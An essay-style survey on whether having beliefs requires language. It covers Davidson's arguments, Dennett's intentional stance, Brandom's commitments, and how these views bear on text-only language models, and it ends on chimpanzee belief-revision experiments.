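# Whether artificial systems need language to have beliefs

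## Belief, aboutness and language: the terms of the question

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a creature needs language to have beliefs. Some, most famously Donald Davidson, have argued that it does. Others think that a dog or a baby can have beliefs without language, and that language makes richer thinking possible. For a long time the debate was mostly about animals and infants, and philosophers mentioned machines only as illustrations. Programs that converse in fluent English have changed that. They have a great deal of language but, in their text-only versions, no body or senses.

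People say "it believes that..." of a thermostat, a dog, a chess program and a conversational language model such as the one behind ChatGPT, but they can hardly mean the same thing each time. "It believes that the room is too cold" seems to mean only that a part inside the thermostat responds to the temperature and switches the boiler on. "It believes that there is food in the kitchen" means more when said of a dog that is hungry, has heard the cupboard open and will try another way round if it finds the door shut. A chess program that "believes its queen is in danger" keeps a record of where the pieces stand and moves the queen away, but it deals with nothing outside the game. A language model asked for the capital of Australia will write that it is Canberra, explain why it isn't Sydney and correct a user who disagrees. It is the only one of the four that can put its supposed belief into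 words, but those words are nearly all the evidence an observer has.

### Belief and aboutness

In everyday English, "belief" often suggests religion or some doubt. Philosophers use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard sense as the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case or regard it as true. Most beliefs in this sense are ordinary, such as that one has a head or that the mug is on the desk, and a person thinks about only a few of them at any moment. A belief can be true or false, and it helps guide what its holder does.

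Belief is one of the states that philosophers call propositional attitudes, along with wanting, fearing, doubting and intending. Each is an attitude toward a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. English speakers state the content of such an attitude with a "that" clause, as when one person hopes that it will snow and another fears that it will. The clause is part of the speaker's description, so using it doesn't by itself show that the believer possesses the sentence. A zoologist can use an English sentence to report what a dog believes, much as she uses numbers to report its weight, and the dog needs no arithmetic to weigh twenty kilos. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether this comparison holds for belief.

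Beliefs are also about things, a property called intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define it as "aboutness". Unlike an iceberg, a belief about icebergs has this property. The term is misleading because it does not refer to doing something on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns that an intention is just one of the many mental states that have intentionality.

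Aboutness is a strange relation in two ways. First, a belief can be about something that doesn't exist, as when people believed in Poseidon, whereas nobody can sit on a chair that doesn't exist. Second, what someone believes can depend on how a thing is described. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone sitting next to Jones is sitting next to the Mad Strangler, but someone can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is.

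Books are about things but have no beliefs. The usual explanation, set out in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, is that a book's sentences have derived intentionality, which means they get their aboutness from the people who write and read them. Original intentionality is the aboutness a system has in its own right, as human minds seem to. Dennett and Haugeland tested the distinction on machines. They imagined a computer that stores an encyclopedia and answers typed questions. Naive users might take it for a person, but it still seems to be just a tool, an encyclopedia with a better index. A chess computer goes a step further, since it has states about the board and a goal of its own, to win. One can still insist that its aboutness and its goal derive from its programmers. Many people have found this idea appealing, and sceptics now say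 something similar about chatbots. Dennett and Haugeland called it a persuasive theme and "not really an argument". They preferred to deny that human minds have any special, underived kind of aboutness.

### Symbols and how they combine

A symbol is a mark, sound or internal state that stands for something by convention or by its role in a system, rather than by resemblance. The word "dog", for example, does not look like a dog. Most of what a language can express comes from combining symbols.

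Linguistic competence is the ability to understand and produce the expressions of a language. From a finite stock of words and rules, a speaker can build and understand a practically unlimited number of new sentences. Linguists and philosophers call this productivity. Because of a related feature, systematicity, anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry" (an example from Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The classic explanation of both features is compositionality, the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts, and the way the parts combine, determine the meaning of the whole. "Jerry", "loves" and "Paul" have the same meanings in both sentences, and only their arrangement differs.

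Thought also seems productive and systematic. A person who can think that dogs are dull and cats are splendid can normally think the reverse. The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that thinking runs on a language of thought, an inner system of representation that is built like a language but need not be spoken, so even a dog might have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this conclusion does not follow automatically, because maps are productive and systematic too. A mapping system that can show the river north of the mountain can also show the mountain north of the river, and it can produce any number of maps from a few elements. So a creature might have systematic thoughts without any sentence-like representations, let alone a spoken language.

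### Three accounts of belief

In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel (2022) contrasts two accounts of what a belief consists in, using the example of someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge.

According to representationalism, she stores an internal state with that content and retrieves it when she wants a drink. To count as a belief, the state must also be available for drawing conclusions and making plans. This view doesn't require a spoken language, and some versions don't require anything like sentences. The American philosopher Fred Dretske started from simple natural indicators. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field and so steer them downward, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. Dretske thought that the magnets represent the direction of safe water. He did not think that the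 bacteria have beliefs, because beliefs require a set of such indicators that are joined together, shaped partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour. To decide whether a machine has a belief, a representationalist would look inside it for a state with the right content and then check what that state does.

Dispositionalism is the view that a belief is a pattern of tendencies to act, speak and feel. A woman who believes there is beer in her fridge will go there when she wants one, say "yes" if a guest asks whether there is any, and feel surprised if she finds the shelf empty. She has the belief whatever mechanism produces this pattern. Schwitzgebel, who defends this account, compares believing to having a personality trait, which people can have to a degree. A man may sincerely argue that women and men are equally intelligent and still be surprised whenever a woman makes a clever remark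 at a meeting. On Schwitzgebel's account, he is in between believing and not believing that they are equally intelligent.

Dispositionalists judge whether a machine has beliefs by whether what it says fits what it does across many situations. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) separates wide versions of this view, which also include dispositions to feel, from narrow versions, which do not, and concludes that a range of artificial systems count as having beliefs on the narrow ones.

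The third account, interpretationism, is that a system has beliefs if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them. Its best-known defender is the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked in *Intentional Systems* (1971) how a player might predict the moves of a chess computer. She could work from its circuits and the laws of physics (the physical stance). She could work from its program, assuming that every part does its job (the design stance). Or she could assume that the machine is rational, consider what it knows about the position and what it is trying to achieve, and expect the move that best serves that aim (the intentional stance). The best chess computers of 1971 were already so complicated that only the intentional stance was of practical use to an opponent. People take the same stance toward a mouse when they predict that it will avoid a hole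 where it can see a cat and go to one where it can see cheese.

An obvious worry about interpretationism is that it would attribute beliefs to anything, even a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, answered that the lectern does not qualify because attributing beliefs to it predicts nothing that the observer did not already know. He also denied that belief is merely in the eye of the beholder. In his example, Martians are such good physicists that they can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order. If they fail to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. An interpretationist therefore asks whether attributing beliefs and desires to a machine yields predictions that are hard to get in any other way. Dennett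 counted even the thermostat as a believer, though a degenerate case, and others have wanted a stricter rule. *AI Wellbeing* uses the name "supplemented interpretationism" for versions that add further conditions. Davidson was also an interpretationist, but his imagined interpreter must make sense of a stranger's language, so his account involves language from the start.

The accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same machine. For example, a chess program might almost always bring its queen out early, although no line of its code contains or implies that instruction. The habit results from many other rules. An opponent can predict the program well by supposing it thinks the queen should come out early, and for an interpretationist that counts strongly in favour of saying it has the belief. A representationalist finds no state with that content, and so has to deny that the program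 has the belief or make an exception.

### When an internal state represents something

Representationalists must explain what makes an internal state stand for anything. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions on which naturalistic theories have converged. The state must carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information, so that altering the state would alter the behaviour in a fitting way. They add that any such theory must allow for the possibility that the state is wrong.

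The difficulty is explaining error. Some state of a frog's nervous system reliably occurs when a fly passes, and it makes the frog snap. Sometimes a bee triggers the same state, and the frog snaps at the bee. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it was about flies or bees all along, and the frog made no mistake, though it is natural to say that it did. By that reasoning no state could ever be mistaken, and each would be merely an effect of its causes, like a footprint.

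The usual solution is to appeal to function. If frogs have this state because it helped their ancestors catch flies, then its function is to detect flies, and it is in error when a bee triggers it. Designers and owners can also supply a function. Dennett and Haugeland describe a vending machine whose coin detector accepts American quarters. In Panama, the quarter-balboa has the same weight and size and puts the detector into the same physical state, but there the balboa is the right coin and the quarter is the slug. The machine's location has changed but its internal workings have not, which is a reason to call its aboutness derived. Likewise, a candle under the thermostat's sensor "fools" it only because somebody wanted it to track the temperature of the room. For a language model, the obvious candidate for a source of function is its training.

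Meeting all three conditions is not enough to make a state a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have internal representations, but leave open whether the models have beliefs, because beliefs also require stable dispositions to act.

### How a language model works

A large language model is a neural network, made of simple units joined by connections with adjustable numerical strengths, called weights. Its developers first train it on vast amounts of text and computer code, often trillions of words. The network receives the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After many repetitions, the network will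 continue "To be or not to" with "be", and will also continue a legal argument or a recipe. At this stage it only completes text and does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of good replies to prompts and then on people's rankings of its answers, to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

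To produce a reply, the model turns each token of the conversation into a long list of numbers. At first the list for "it" is the same whatever the sentence. The lists then pass through many layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention adds to every token's list some information from the tokens most relevant to it. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the list for "it" comes to carry information about "class". From the final layer the model computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. A reply of three hundred words takes several hundred such rounds. The weights stay as they were throughout the conversation, and only the activity inside the network changes. It is tempting to conclude that the model does nothing but predict words. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription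 fallacy, because it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. (Natural selection favoured frogs that left offspring, and frogs nevertheless catch flies.)

### Two claims about language, and a question about machines

The necessity claim is that nothing without a language can have beliefs. The weaker advantage claim is that language gives its users powers of thought that systems without it lack or have only to a small degree. Dennett rejected the necessity claim and accepted something close to the advantage claim. He was willing to say that a clam believes there is danger nearby, but he doubted that any creature could come to want a two-egg mushroom omelet, French bread and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy without words.

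Whether language models have the abilities these claims mention is a separate question, and much of it is empirical. It includes whether they can build and understand new expressions, give a symbol a new meaning, or use a word to refer to something in the world, and whether any of their internal states work as beliefs.

If the necessity claim is true, the thermostat, the dog and the chess program have no beliefs. The language model may also have none, because it has met one requirement at most. A sceptic can still argue that its words mean nothing, or that its answers shift too much from prompt to prompt to express beliefs. If the claim is false, the dog may well have beliefs, and whether the thermostat does depends on the account of belief. The language model's case remains open, because a system can lack beliefs for reasons unrelated to language.

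If the necessity claim is true, the advantage claim is true too, since having beliefs at all would be one of the advantages of language. But establishing the advantage claim would not show that the dog has no beliefs. Both claims could also be false, if language merely let creatures announce thoughts they would have had anyway.

Experiments on language models do not refute either claim, since neither implies that skill with sentences is enough for belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models behave coherently enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts what they do. An interpretationist may think this mostly answers whether the models have beliefs. The paper leaves open what would justify using the word "belief", and notes that a sceptic could accept all its results.

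## Arguments that only language users can have beliefs

René Descartes thought that conversation would always distinguish a machine from a person. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he took monkeys to be machines and wrote that nobody could tell a real monkey from a machine with the same organs and outward shape. A machine in human shape might even speak, asking what you wanted when you touched it in one place and crying out in pain when you touched it in another. But it could never arrange words in different ways to answer the meaning of whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can.

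Descartes's reason was partly about engineering. He supposed that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each thing it does, whereas reason is a universal instrument that works in any situation. No machine, he thought, could in practice hold enough parts to handle every situation as reason can. He added a second test on the same grounds. A machine might do some things better than any person, but it would fail at others, which would show that it didn't act from knowledge.

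Descartes thought that anything that passed the test would have reason, which for him meant an immaterial soul. In a letter of 1649 to the English philosopher Henry More, he called speech the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body. Fellows quotes the letter in *Animal Belief*, a paper for the 1998 World Congress of Philosophy, and notes that a materialist could drop the soul and keep the claim about speech. But a creature may have thoughts and give no sign of them. Descartes conceded in the same letter that nobody can prove animals have no thoughts, because the human mind cannot reach into their hearts. Showing that belief requires language therefore takes an argument that creatures without language have no beliefs to signal, and Donald Davidson offered several.

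### The cat and the oak tree

One argument starts from a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases the neighbour's cat, which runs at an oak tree, swerves at the last moment and goes up a maple. The dog misses the swerve and barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought anyone would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson asked exactly what the dog is supposed to think, and whether it also thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, since the oak is that tree. In a person these would be two beliefs, just as believing that Jones is harmless differs from believing that the Mad Strangler is, even if they are the same man. Unlike the dog, a person could tell us which of the two she held.

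The argument runs like this:

1. A belief has a definite content, such as that the cat went up the oak and not merely that it went up the oldest tree in sight.
2. A belief gets its content from its place among many others. Nobody can believe anything about a tree without believing a good deal about trees, for example that they have leaves and roots and don't fly.
3. Only speech can show which of these contents a creature has in mind, and whether the surrounding beliefs are there at all.
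4. So a creature without speech has no beliefs.

Davidson thought there is no reason to say a belief is about trees unless the believer has enough other beliefs about trees, though he did not think there was a fixed list that everyone must hold. Fellows makes the same point with a bone-shaped piece of plastic on a lawn. A man takes it for a bone, and so, apparently, does his dog, which bites it and drops it. The man's mistake makes sense because he knows what bones and plastic are, but did the dog, on biting it, come to believe that it was not made of calcium? Fellows reports a reply from the philosopher George Graham, that the dog thinks of trees and bones with its own, smaller stock of concepts. Fellows answers that this assumes what is in dispute. But it is also an assumption that a dog must have either a network of beliefs like a person's or none at all.

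The claim that only speech can separate one content from another looks too strong. Fellows himself describes a case that counts against it. A man comes home to a dark house and his dog rushes at him growling, but when he turns on the light, the growls turn to whimpers. It is natural to say that the dog hadn't realised the intruder was its master. The dog showed without words that it had taken the same man first as an intruder and then as its master. Nothing it does will show whether it thinks of a tree as the oldest in sight, but that may only mean that it has no thoughts about the ages of trees.

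In "Thought and Talk" Davidson wrote that without speech the evidence cannot justify the fine distinctions people make when they attribute thoughts. Even if that is right, the dog may still believe something, though an observer can't say precisely what. Davidson would have rejected this reply because he held that having a thought requires at least the possibility of demonstrating a grasp of its content, so two thoughts can't differ in a way that could never show. An interpretationist may well accept this requirement, but a representationalist has no reason to.

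The philosopher Adina Roskies found a more basic fault. Beliefs have definite contents, and so do sentences, but it doesn't follow that a creature needs sentences to have beliefs. That would follow only if nothing except language could supply definite content, which Davidson didn't show. Fodor's language of thought, for one, would supply it to an animal that never speaks. (Roskies also doubted that all human beliefs are so definite.)

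### Believing and having the concept of belief

Davidson rested more weight on a different argument. It appears in *Thought and talk* (1975) and again in "Rational Animals", from which Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, quotes its three premises:

1. All propositional attitudes require a background of beliefs.
2. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have language.
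4. So a creature without language has no beliefs, and no other propositional attitudes either.

Few people quarrel with the first premise. Nobody can hope that it will rain without believing something about rain.

Davidson argued that a believer must have the concept of belief. A belief can be true or false, and he thought nobody could have one without understanding that it might be mistaken. Someone who understands this grasps the contrast between how things are and how she takes them to be, which Davidson called the concept of objective truth. He gave the example of a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, reaches in, finds nothing and is surprised. The man now believes that his earlier belief was false, so he has the idea of a world that doesn't depend on what he thinks.

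In the posthumous collection *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) argued that simpler creatures can tell things apart without having concepts. Otherwise, he said, people would have to credit sunflowers with the concepts of day and night. In his view, an earthworm that eats poison has done what its nature makes it do. An observer may call this a mistake, but the worm has not mistaken one thing for another. Davidson also imagined a robot built to survive in hostile country, with sensors, defences and the capacity to learn. It too would make mistakes only from its designers' point of view.

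The sunflower example shows that telling things apart is not enough for belief, but it doesn't show that a believer must also understand error. Davidson admitted that it is hard to say what must be added, and there are other candidates, such as Dretske's conditions, which a dog might meet without ever reflecting on whether it is right. Even Fellows, who ends up siding with Davidson, asks why an animal must monitor its beliefs when changes in the world can cancel old ones and cause new ones without any reflection.

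A creature can show surprise without speaking, but whether this helps settle if belief requires language depends on what "surprise" means. A dog that hears its bowl rattle and finds it empty may search about and whine because the world hasn't matched what it expected. If that counts as surprise, then infants and monkeys show it in experiments, and it doesn't require language. By "surprise", Davidson meant coming to believe that one's earlier belief was false. That does require the concept of belief, but nobody can tell whether a dog is surprised in this sense without first deciding whether it has beliefs about its beliefs. By 1995 Davidson himself said that surprise can't explain where the concept of truth comes from, because only someone who already has the concept can be surprised.

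In "Thought and Talk", Davidson defended the claim that the concept of belief requires language by appealing to what he called radical interpretation, the task of interpreting speakers of a wholly unknown language. To work out what their sentences mean, an interpreter has to make assumptions about what they believe, so she needs the concept of belief. Fellows points out that this supports the converse of Davidson's claim. It suggests that anyone who can interpret a language has the concept of belief, but leaves open whether someone without language could have the concept.

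### Two speakers and a shared world

Davidson tried to fill this gap in "Rational Animals" with an analogy. Surveyors work out how far away a tower is by sighting it from two points and measuring the distance between those points. Davidson thought a man bolted to the ground could see the tower's direction but could make no sense of the question of how far away it was. Likewise, he suggested, a solitary creature can respond to the world but can make no sense of the idea that the world might differ from how it seems. For that it needs a second viewpoint, which another speaker provides, and language connects the two. He called this triangulation, and Verheggen notes in *Donald Davidson* that it occupied him for the last fifteen years of his life.

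The analogy is not a proof, and Davidson didn't offer it as one. Ludwig reconstructs the argument behind it:

1. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have the concept of error.
2. To have the concept of error, there must be something in the creature's experience to which it can apply that concept.
3. Only communication with another speaker provides this.
4. So only a creature that communicates has the concept of belief.

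Ludwig mainly objects to the claim about communication. A single person can supply both viewpoints by moving or waiting. Suppose she sees a man on a hillside, walks toward him and finds a withered tree. She knows that men don't turn into trees, so she must give up one of her beliefs. If she has the concept of a false belief, she can often apply it to her own past beliefs. The second viewpoint might also belong to a creature that doesn't talk. If someone can see that a dog has been fooled about the cat, she can contrast the dog's view with her own. Davidson would deny that the dog has a view, but he can't assume that here, because it is what the argument is supposed to establish.

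Ludwig also asks how much experience the concept of error requires. Having a concept usually means being able to apply it when the occasion arises, so a person might have the concept of error without ever having talked to anyone, provided that she could. It might even be enough that she seems to herself to be talking to someone when nobody is there. On these looser readings, a believer still needs language but doesn't need to have actually talked with anyone.

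Davidson also used triangulation to explain how thoughts come to be about particular things. When a child learns to say "dog", a chain of causes runs from the animal through the light it reflects to the child's eyes and brain. Davidson held that the word is about the dog, rather than the pattern on the retina, because a teacher is responding to the dog as well. The teacher encourages the child's use of "dog" in situations that strike them both as alike, and the dog is where the two causal chains meet. Ludwig concludes that this helps very little, because the chains can meet in more than one place. The teacher and child are also both responding to whatever brought the dog into the room.

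Roskies doubted that any of this requires speech, because two creatures can attend to the same object and respond to each other by acting together. She added that a creature can treat another as a second viewpoint only if it already takes that other to be part of an external world, so triangulation can't be the source of the idea of an external world. Davidson held that wordless interaction is at best necessary, not sufficient. He wrote in 1991 that only communication makes creatures aware that they share thoughts and a world, which states his position clearly but adds no argument for it.

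Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads Davidson as claiming only that nobody will ever be in a position to confirm that dogs think, not that they don't, because many different systems of belief would fit a speechless creature's behaviour equally well. Davidson gives this reading some support in "Thought and Talk", where he describes what he has outlined as "not an argument, but a proposal". The reading fits the argument about the oak tree but is hard to reconcile with the later essays. In 1995 Davidson said he wanted to argue that all the propositional attitudes depend on language, and he said that only creatures in communication with others have access to the concept of truth that thought requires.

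### Does "concept of belief" keep its meaning?

According to Roskies, the argument from the concept of belief persuades people because its central phrase shifts in meaning. Pompe-Alama (2015) reviews her case for this in *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*.

In a demanding sense, having the concept of belief requires understanding that someone else can have a false picture of the world. Psychologists test this by asking a child where another person will look for an object that somebody moved while that person was away. Most children get the standard version wrong until they are about four. If believing required the concept in this sense, most three-year-olds would have no beliefs even though they can talk, which is absurd. In a weak sense, having the concept only means appreciating that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Every believer more plausibly has the concept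 in this sense, but experiments suggest that infants and monkeys have it too, without language. Roskies also considered an intermediate sense, the ability to attribute mental representations to oneself and others. She thought the evidence on this ability was less clear, but saw no reason why a creature should need it to have beliefs.

So if "the concept of belief" means the same thing in both premises, at least one of them is false or unsupported. If it has the weak meaning in "believers need the concept of belief" and the demanding one in "the concept of belief needs language", both premises look true, but the conclusion does not follow.

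A defender of Davidson could object that Roskies makes the weak sense too weak. An infant who stares at an unexpected number of toys registers a mismatch, but so does a thermostat, and Davidson would not have said that either thereby understands that it was wrong. The defender can require more than this, and perhaps the stricter requirement does take language to meet. But the more the concept of belief includes, the harder it is to accept that a dog must have it to believe that there is food in the kitchen. Pompe-Alama makes a natural distinction here. A thinker may need the concept to recognise one of her states as a belief, but she can have the belief without recognising it as one. Pompe-Alama suspects that philosophers overlook this because they experience their own thinking as inner speech, although people also think in images, for example when they mentally rotate a shape.

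Fellows tried to repair both premises. To show that having the concept of belief requires language, he argued that anyone who has it must be able to distinguish a change in her beliefs from a change in the world. Sentences help her do this because their meanings stay fairly stable. She can hold on to the sentence "there is a bone on the lawn" and compare it with what other people believe and with the lawn itself. But this argument has the same fault he had found in Davidson's. It shows that language is one way to tell the two kinds of change apart, but not that it is the only way.

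Fellows's argument that believers need the concept of belief is more original. If all red things were round and all round things were red, "red" and "round" would still be different concepts, because something *could* be red and square. Having a concept therefore involves knowing how it would apply to merely possible things. Fellows took his account of reasoning about possibilities from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. On this account, someone working out what would happen if the bridge were closed adds "the bridge is closed" to their beliefs, changes as few of the others as they need to keep them all consistent, and sees what follows. Beliefs are consistent if they could all be true together, so Fellows concluded that anyone who reasons this way has the concept of truth, and with it the concept of belief.

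The last step is doubtful, because a creature can follow a procedure without having the concepts that a philosopher uses to describe it. A chess program, for example, works out what would happen if it moved its queen and keeps its record of the board consistent while it does so, but nothing in it represents consistency or truth. Fellows's later article, *Animal Belief* (2000), keeps both arguments, but says that Davidson's own argument is inadequate as it stands and that denying beliefs to animals has no moral implications. A reply in the same journal, *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002), finds the new arguments unpersuasive and questions the strategy of giving the concept of belief such a special role.

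### Commitments and reasons

The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom reached a similar conclusion by considering justification. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), Sellars argued that when we call someone's state knowledge, we place it in what he called the space of reasons, where people justify what they say, rather than just describing it. Brandom built this idea into a theory of language and belief in *Making It Explicit* (1994).

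Brandom's standard example is a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but iron also rusts reliably in the wet, and nobody thinks that iron is classifying its surroundings. Unlike the parrot, a person who says "That's red" commits herself to the thing's being coloured and rules out its being green. If someone challenges her, she owes a reason ("I'm looking straight at it"), and she should take the claim back if she can't give one or learns that the light in the room is red.

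On Brandom's account, believing something is taking on a commitment within a social practice. Participants keep score by tracking what the others have committed themselves to, what follows from those commitments, and whether the others are entitled to them. Davidson required a believer to understand that it could be wrong, whereas Brandom requires that its claims count as contributions to a practice it shares with others. Brandom holds that nothing outside this practice has beliefs in the full sense.

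One objection is that a person can be committed to a claim without believing it. Anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to every theorem that follows from them, but nobody believes all those theorems, and an unnoticed commitment doesn't guide what anyone does. Brandom recognised the difference and often preferred the term "doxastic commitment" to "belief". A critic could therefore say that he has given a good account of asserting, but that something else moves the dog toward the kitchen.

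The main objection is that the practice of giving reasons seems to require participants who already have beliefs. Each participant has to take the others to be committed to things, and taking someone to be committed looks very much like having a belief about her. Brandom answered that people at first do this in practice, before anyone can put it into words, for instance by punishing those who go back on what they said. This may explain how the practice begins, but it weakens the case against animal belief. If a person's wordless behaviour can amount to taking someone to be committed, it takes a further argument to show that a dog's wordless behaviour can't amount to taking the cat to be in the tree.

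Davidson's "Thought and Talk" opens by granting that speaking depends on thinking: someone who says "The candle is out" must intend to say something true and must believe that her words will do so. He concluded that neither thought nor speech comes first and that the two have to be understood together. Bar-On (2019), in *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought*, contrasts this with the philosopher Paul Grice's view that speakers need quite sophisticated thoughts before their words can mean anything. If Grice was right, the claim that belief requires language reverses the actual dependence.

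### Would a language model satisfy these philosophers?

A language model can give a fitting answer to nearly anything a person types. Descartes said that no machine could do this, so his test, taken literally, implies that the model has reason and therefore a soul. He would probably have withdrawn the test instead. It depended on his estimate that a machine could not, in practice, hold enough different arrangements to answer this way, and a network with billions of adjustable weights shows that the estimate was wrong. Without it, his argument about what machines can do gives no reason to treat fluent conversation as a certain sign of thought. A modern Cartesian might add that the model learned from text that people wrote, so the thought behind its sentences could be theirs.

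In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson discussed Alan Turing's proposal to judge whether a computer can think by conversing with it through a terminal. He argued that the questioner can't tell whether the machine itself means anything, even if its replies might be so good that thought must be responsible for them somewhere. She can see that its sentences are grammatical and suit her questions, but not how its words connect with things in the world, and a programmer may have made that connection for it. Davidson proposed putting the machine where she can watch it deal with objects that she can also see.

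Davidson held that a machine would also need the right history to have beliefs. He imagined a computer with sensors, programmed to produce "That's a dog" when a dog is in range. If it has never encountered a dog before, he said, it can't mean dog by the word. He applied the same requirement to living things. If lightning struck a log in a swamp and accidentally produced an exact physical copy of Davidson, the copy would answer questions in what sounded like English, but it would have no thoughts, because it had never encountered the things it seemed to be talking about. He did not think it mattered what a thinker was made of or whether it had been manufactured, and he said that nothing in his argument showed that a computer could not think.

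He did not live to see a modern language model, so any verdict on one is an inference from what he wrote about the computers he knew. One of his complaints about those computers looks out of date. A computer could report that a certain flight leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30, he wrote, but it didn't know this, because it had no idea what a flight was or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He thought that someone could in principle add all the missing information. A language model can explain at length what flights are, where Turin is and how the days of the week go, so it has at least the verbal form of the large network that he required. But a model trained only on text has had no dealings with aeroplanes or dogs. On Davidson's account its sentences about them would have meaning for its readers and give no reason to think that the model meant anything by them. (Some philosophers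 think that it could borrow a connection to dogs from the people whose words it learned, as speakers borrow names from one another.)

Talk about error would not persuade Davidson either. A model can produce an explanation of the difference between truth and belief, and when a user objects, it can write "I was mistaken" and give a better answer. If those words mean what they seem to mean, the model has the concept of error and meets Davidson's central condition. But he thought conversation couldn't settle whether the model's words mean anything. Nor would he have been persuaded by the fact that training corrects a model's mistakes. In a 1997 essay that Couto quotes, he wrote that toilet training a dog or a child is like repairing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. The correction changes what the creature tends to do without teaching it that its earlier behavior was incorrect. Adjusting a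 model's weights after a wrong prediction seems to be correction of this sort. Revising an answer during a conversation is less obviously so, because the model produces a reason for the change and can apply it to the next case.

Conversation about a shared world comes closest to what Davidson wanted. When a person discusses her garden with a text-only model, they respond to each other, but only she responds to the garden, so his triangle lacks the side between the model and the garden. The final stage of training somewhat resembles his teacher and learner, since people reward the answers they find appropriate, but usually the only thing both respond to is a piece of text. A model that sees through a camera or controls a robot can respond to the same dog as the person standing next to it. If it had also learned about dogs partly through such encounters, it would be hard to say which of Davidson's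 conditions it failed, except perhaps his requirement that a thinker physically resemble a person in important ways. He left unclear how much resemblance he had in mind. Anyone who accepts Ludwig's looser readings of the argument from error could require only that a system be able to respond to another speaker as someone who might be right where it is wrong, whatever its past dealings with dogs.

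Sellars and Brandom set conditions that depend less on contact with objects, and a language model comes closer to meeting them than the parrot does. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton uses the example "The capital of France is Paris". A model that produces this sentence will also accept that Paris is in France, reject the claim that the capital is Lyon, and adjust when challenged. Leighton concludes that language models already take part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, in the sense that they respond to its rules. But he denies that they own their commitments, which would mean treating their claims as something others can hold them accountable for. This is Leighton's extension of the pragmatist approach, not a claim Sellars or Brandom made about language models. He also assumes that the models have no beliefs, so his paper isn't independent evidence for that.

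The distinction is still useful because it identifies what a follower of Brandom would have to look for. In a single conversation, a model can defend a claim, concede a point and withdraw what it said. But its weights don't change while it does so, and it starts the next conversation with no trace of the concession unless someone gives it a record. If a person behaved like that, others would soon stop treating her assertions as commitments. Researchers can measure how far models stick to what they say, both across conversations and in what they go on to do. Memory alone would not settle the matter for Brandom, though, since a diary also contains a record of claims. The model would have to treat the record as its own, and other speakers would need some reason to hold the model, and not just the company that runs it, to those claims.

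## Belief without language in animals, people and machines

A single believer without a language would refute the claim that belief requires language. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed many candidates, from chimpanzees to thermostats. For each one, a defender of the claim has to show either that it has some language or that it has no beliefs.

The dispute about apes is nearly all about whether they have beliefs, rather than whether they have language. Some animals do combine calls. Scott-Phillips and Heintz (2022), in *Animal Communication in Linguistic and Cognitive Perspective*, describe putty-nosed monkeys that give one call mainly for leopards and another mainly for eagles, and combine the two to set the group travelling. But they report no evidence that any animal can build an unlimited number of messages this way, as people can with sentences. Bacteria gave the same pattern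 of results as the monkeys in a similar experiment. Cartmill (2023), in *Overcoming bias in the comparison of human language and animal communication*, thinks animal signals and language differ in degree, and that researchers exaggerate the difference by looking only for fixed codes in animals. But she says no animal has any of the features of language to the degree that people do.

### Chimpanzees weighing evidence

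In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (*Science*, 2025), experimenters at a sanctuary in Uganda hid food in one of two boxes, gave a chimpanzee a clue and let it choose. They then gave a clue favouring the other box and let it choose again. The weak clue was the rattle of food in a shaken box, and the strong clue was the sight of the food. The chimpanzees mostly switched when the second clue was the stronger one and kept to their first choice when it was the weaker. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract that covers some of the same work, reports this pattern in two experiments with fifteen animals. In each experiment, the probability of getting the pattern by chance was below one in a thousand.

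A chimpanzee could do this by going wherever the most striking clue pointed, with no lasting view about where the food was. Further experiments make that explanation less likely. In one, described in 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, the experimenters added an empty box and then took away the box with the strong clue. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue over the empty one, so they had not forgotten the weak clue when a stronger one appeared. In another, a second shake of the same box changed their choices less than a new kind of clue did, such as the sight of another piece of food dropping in.

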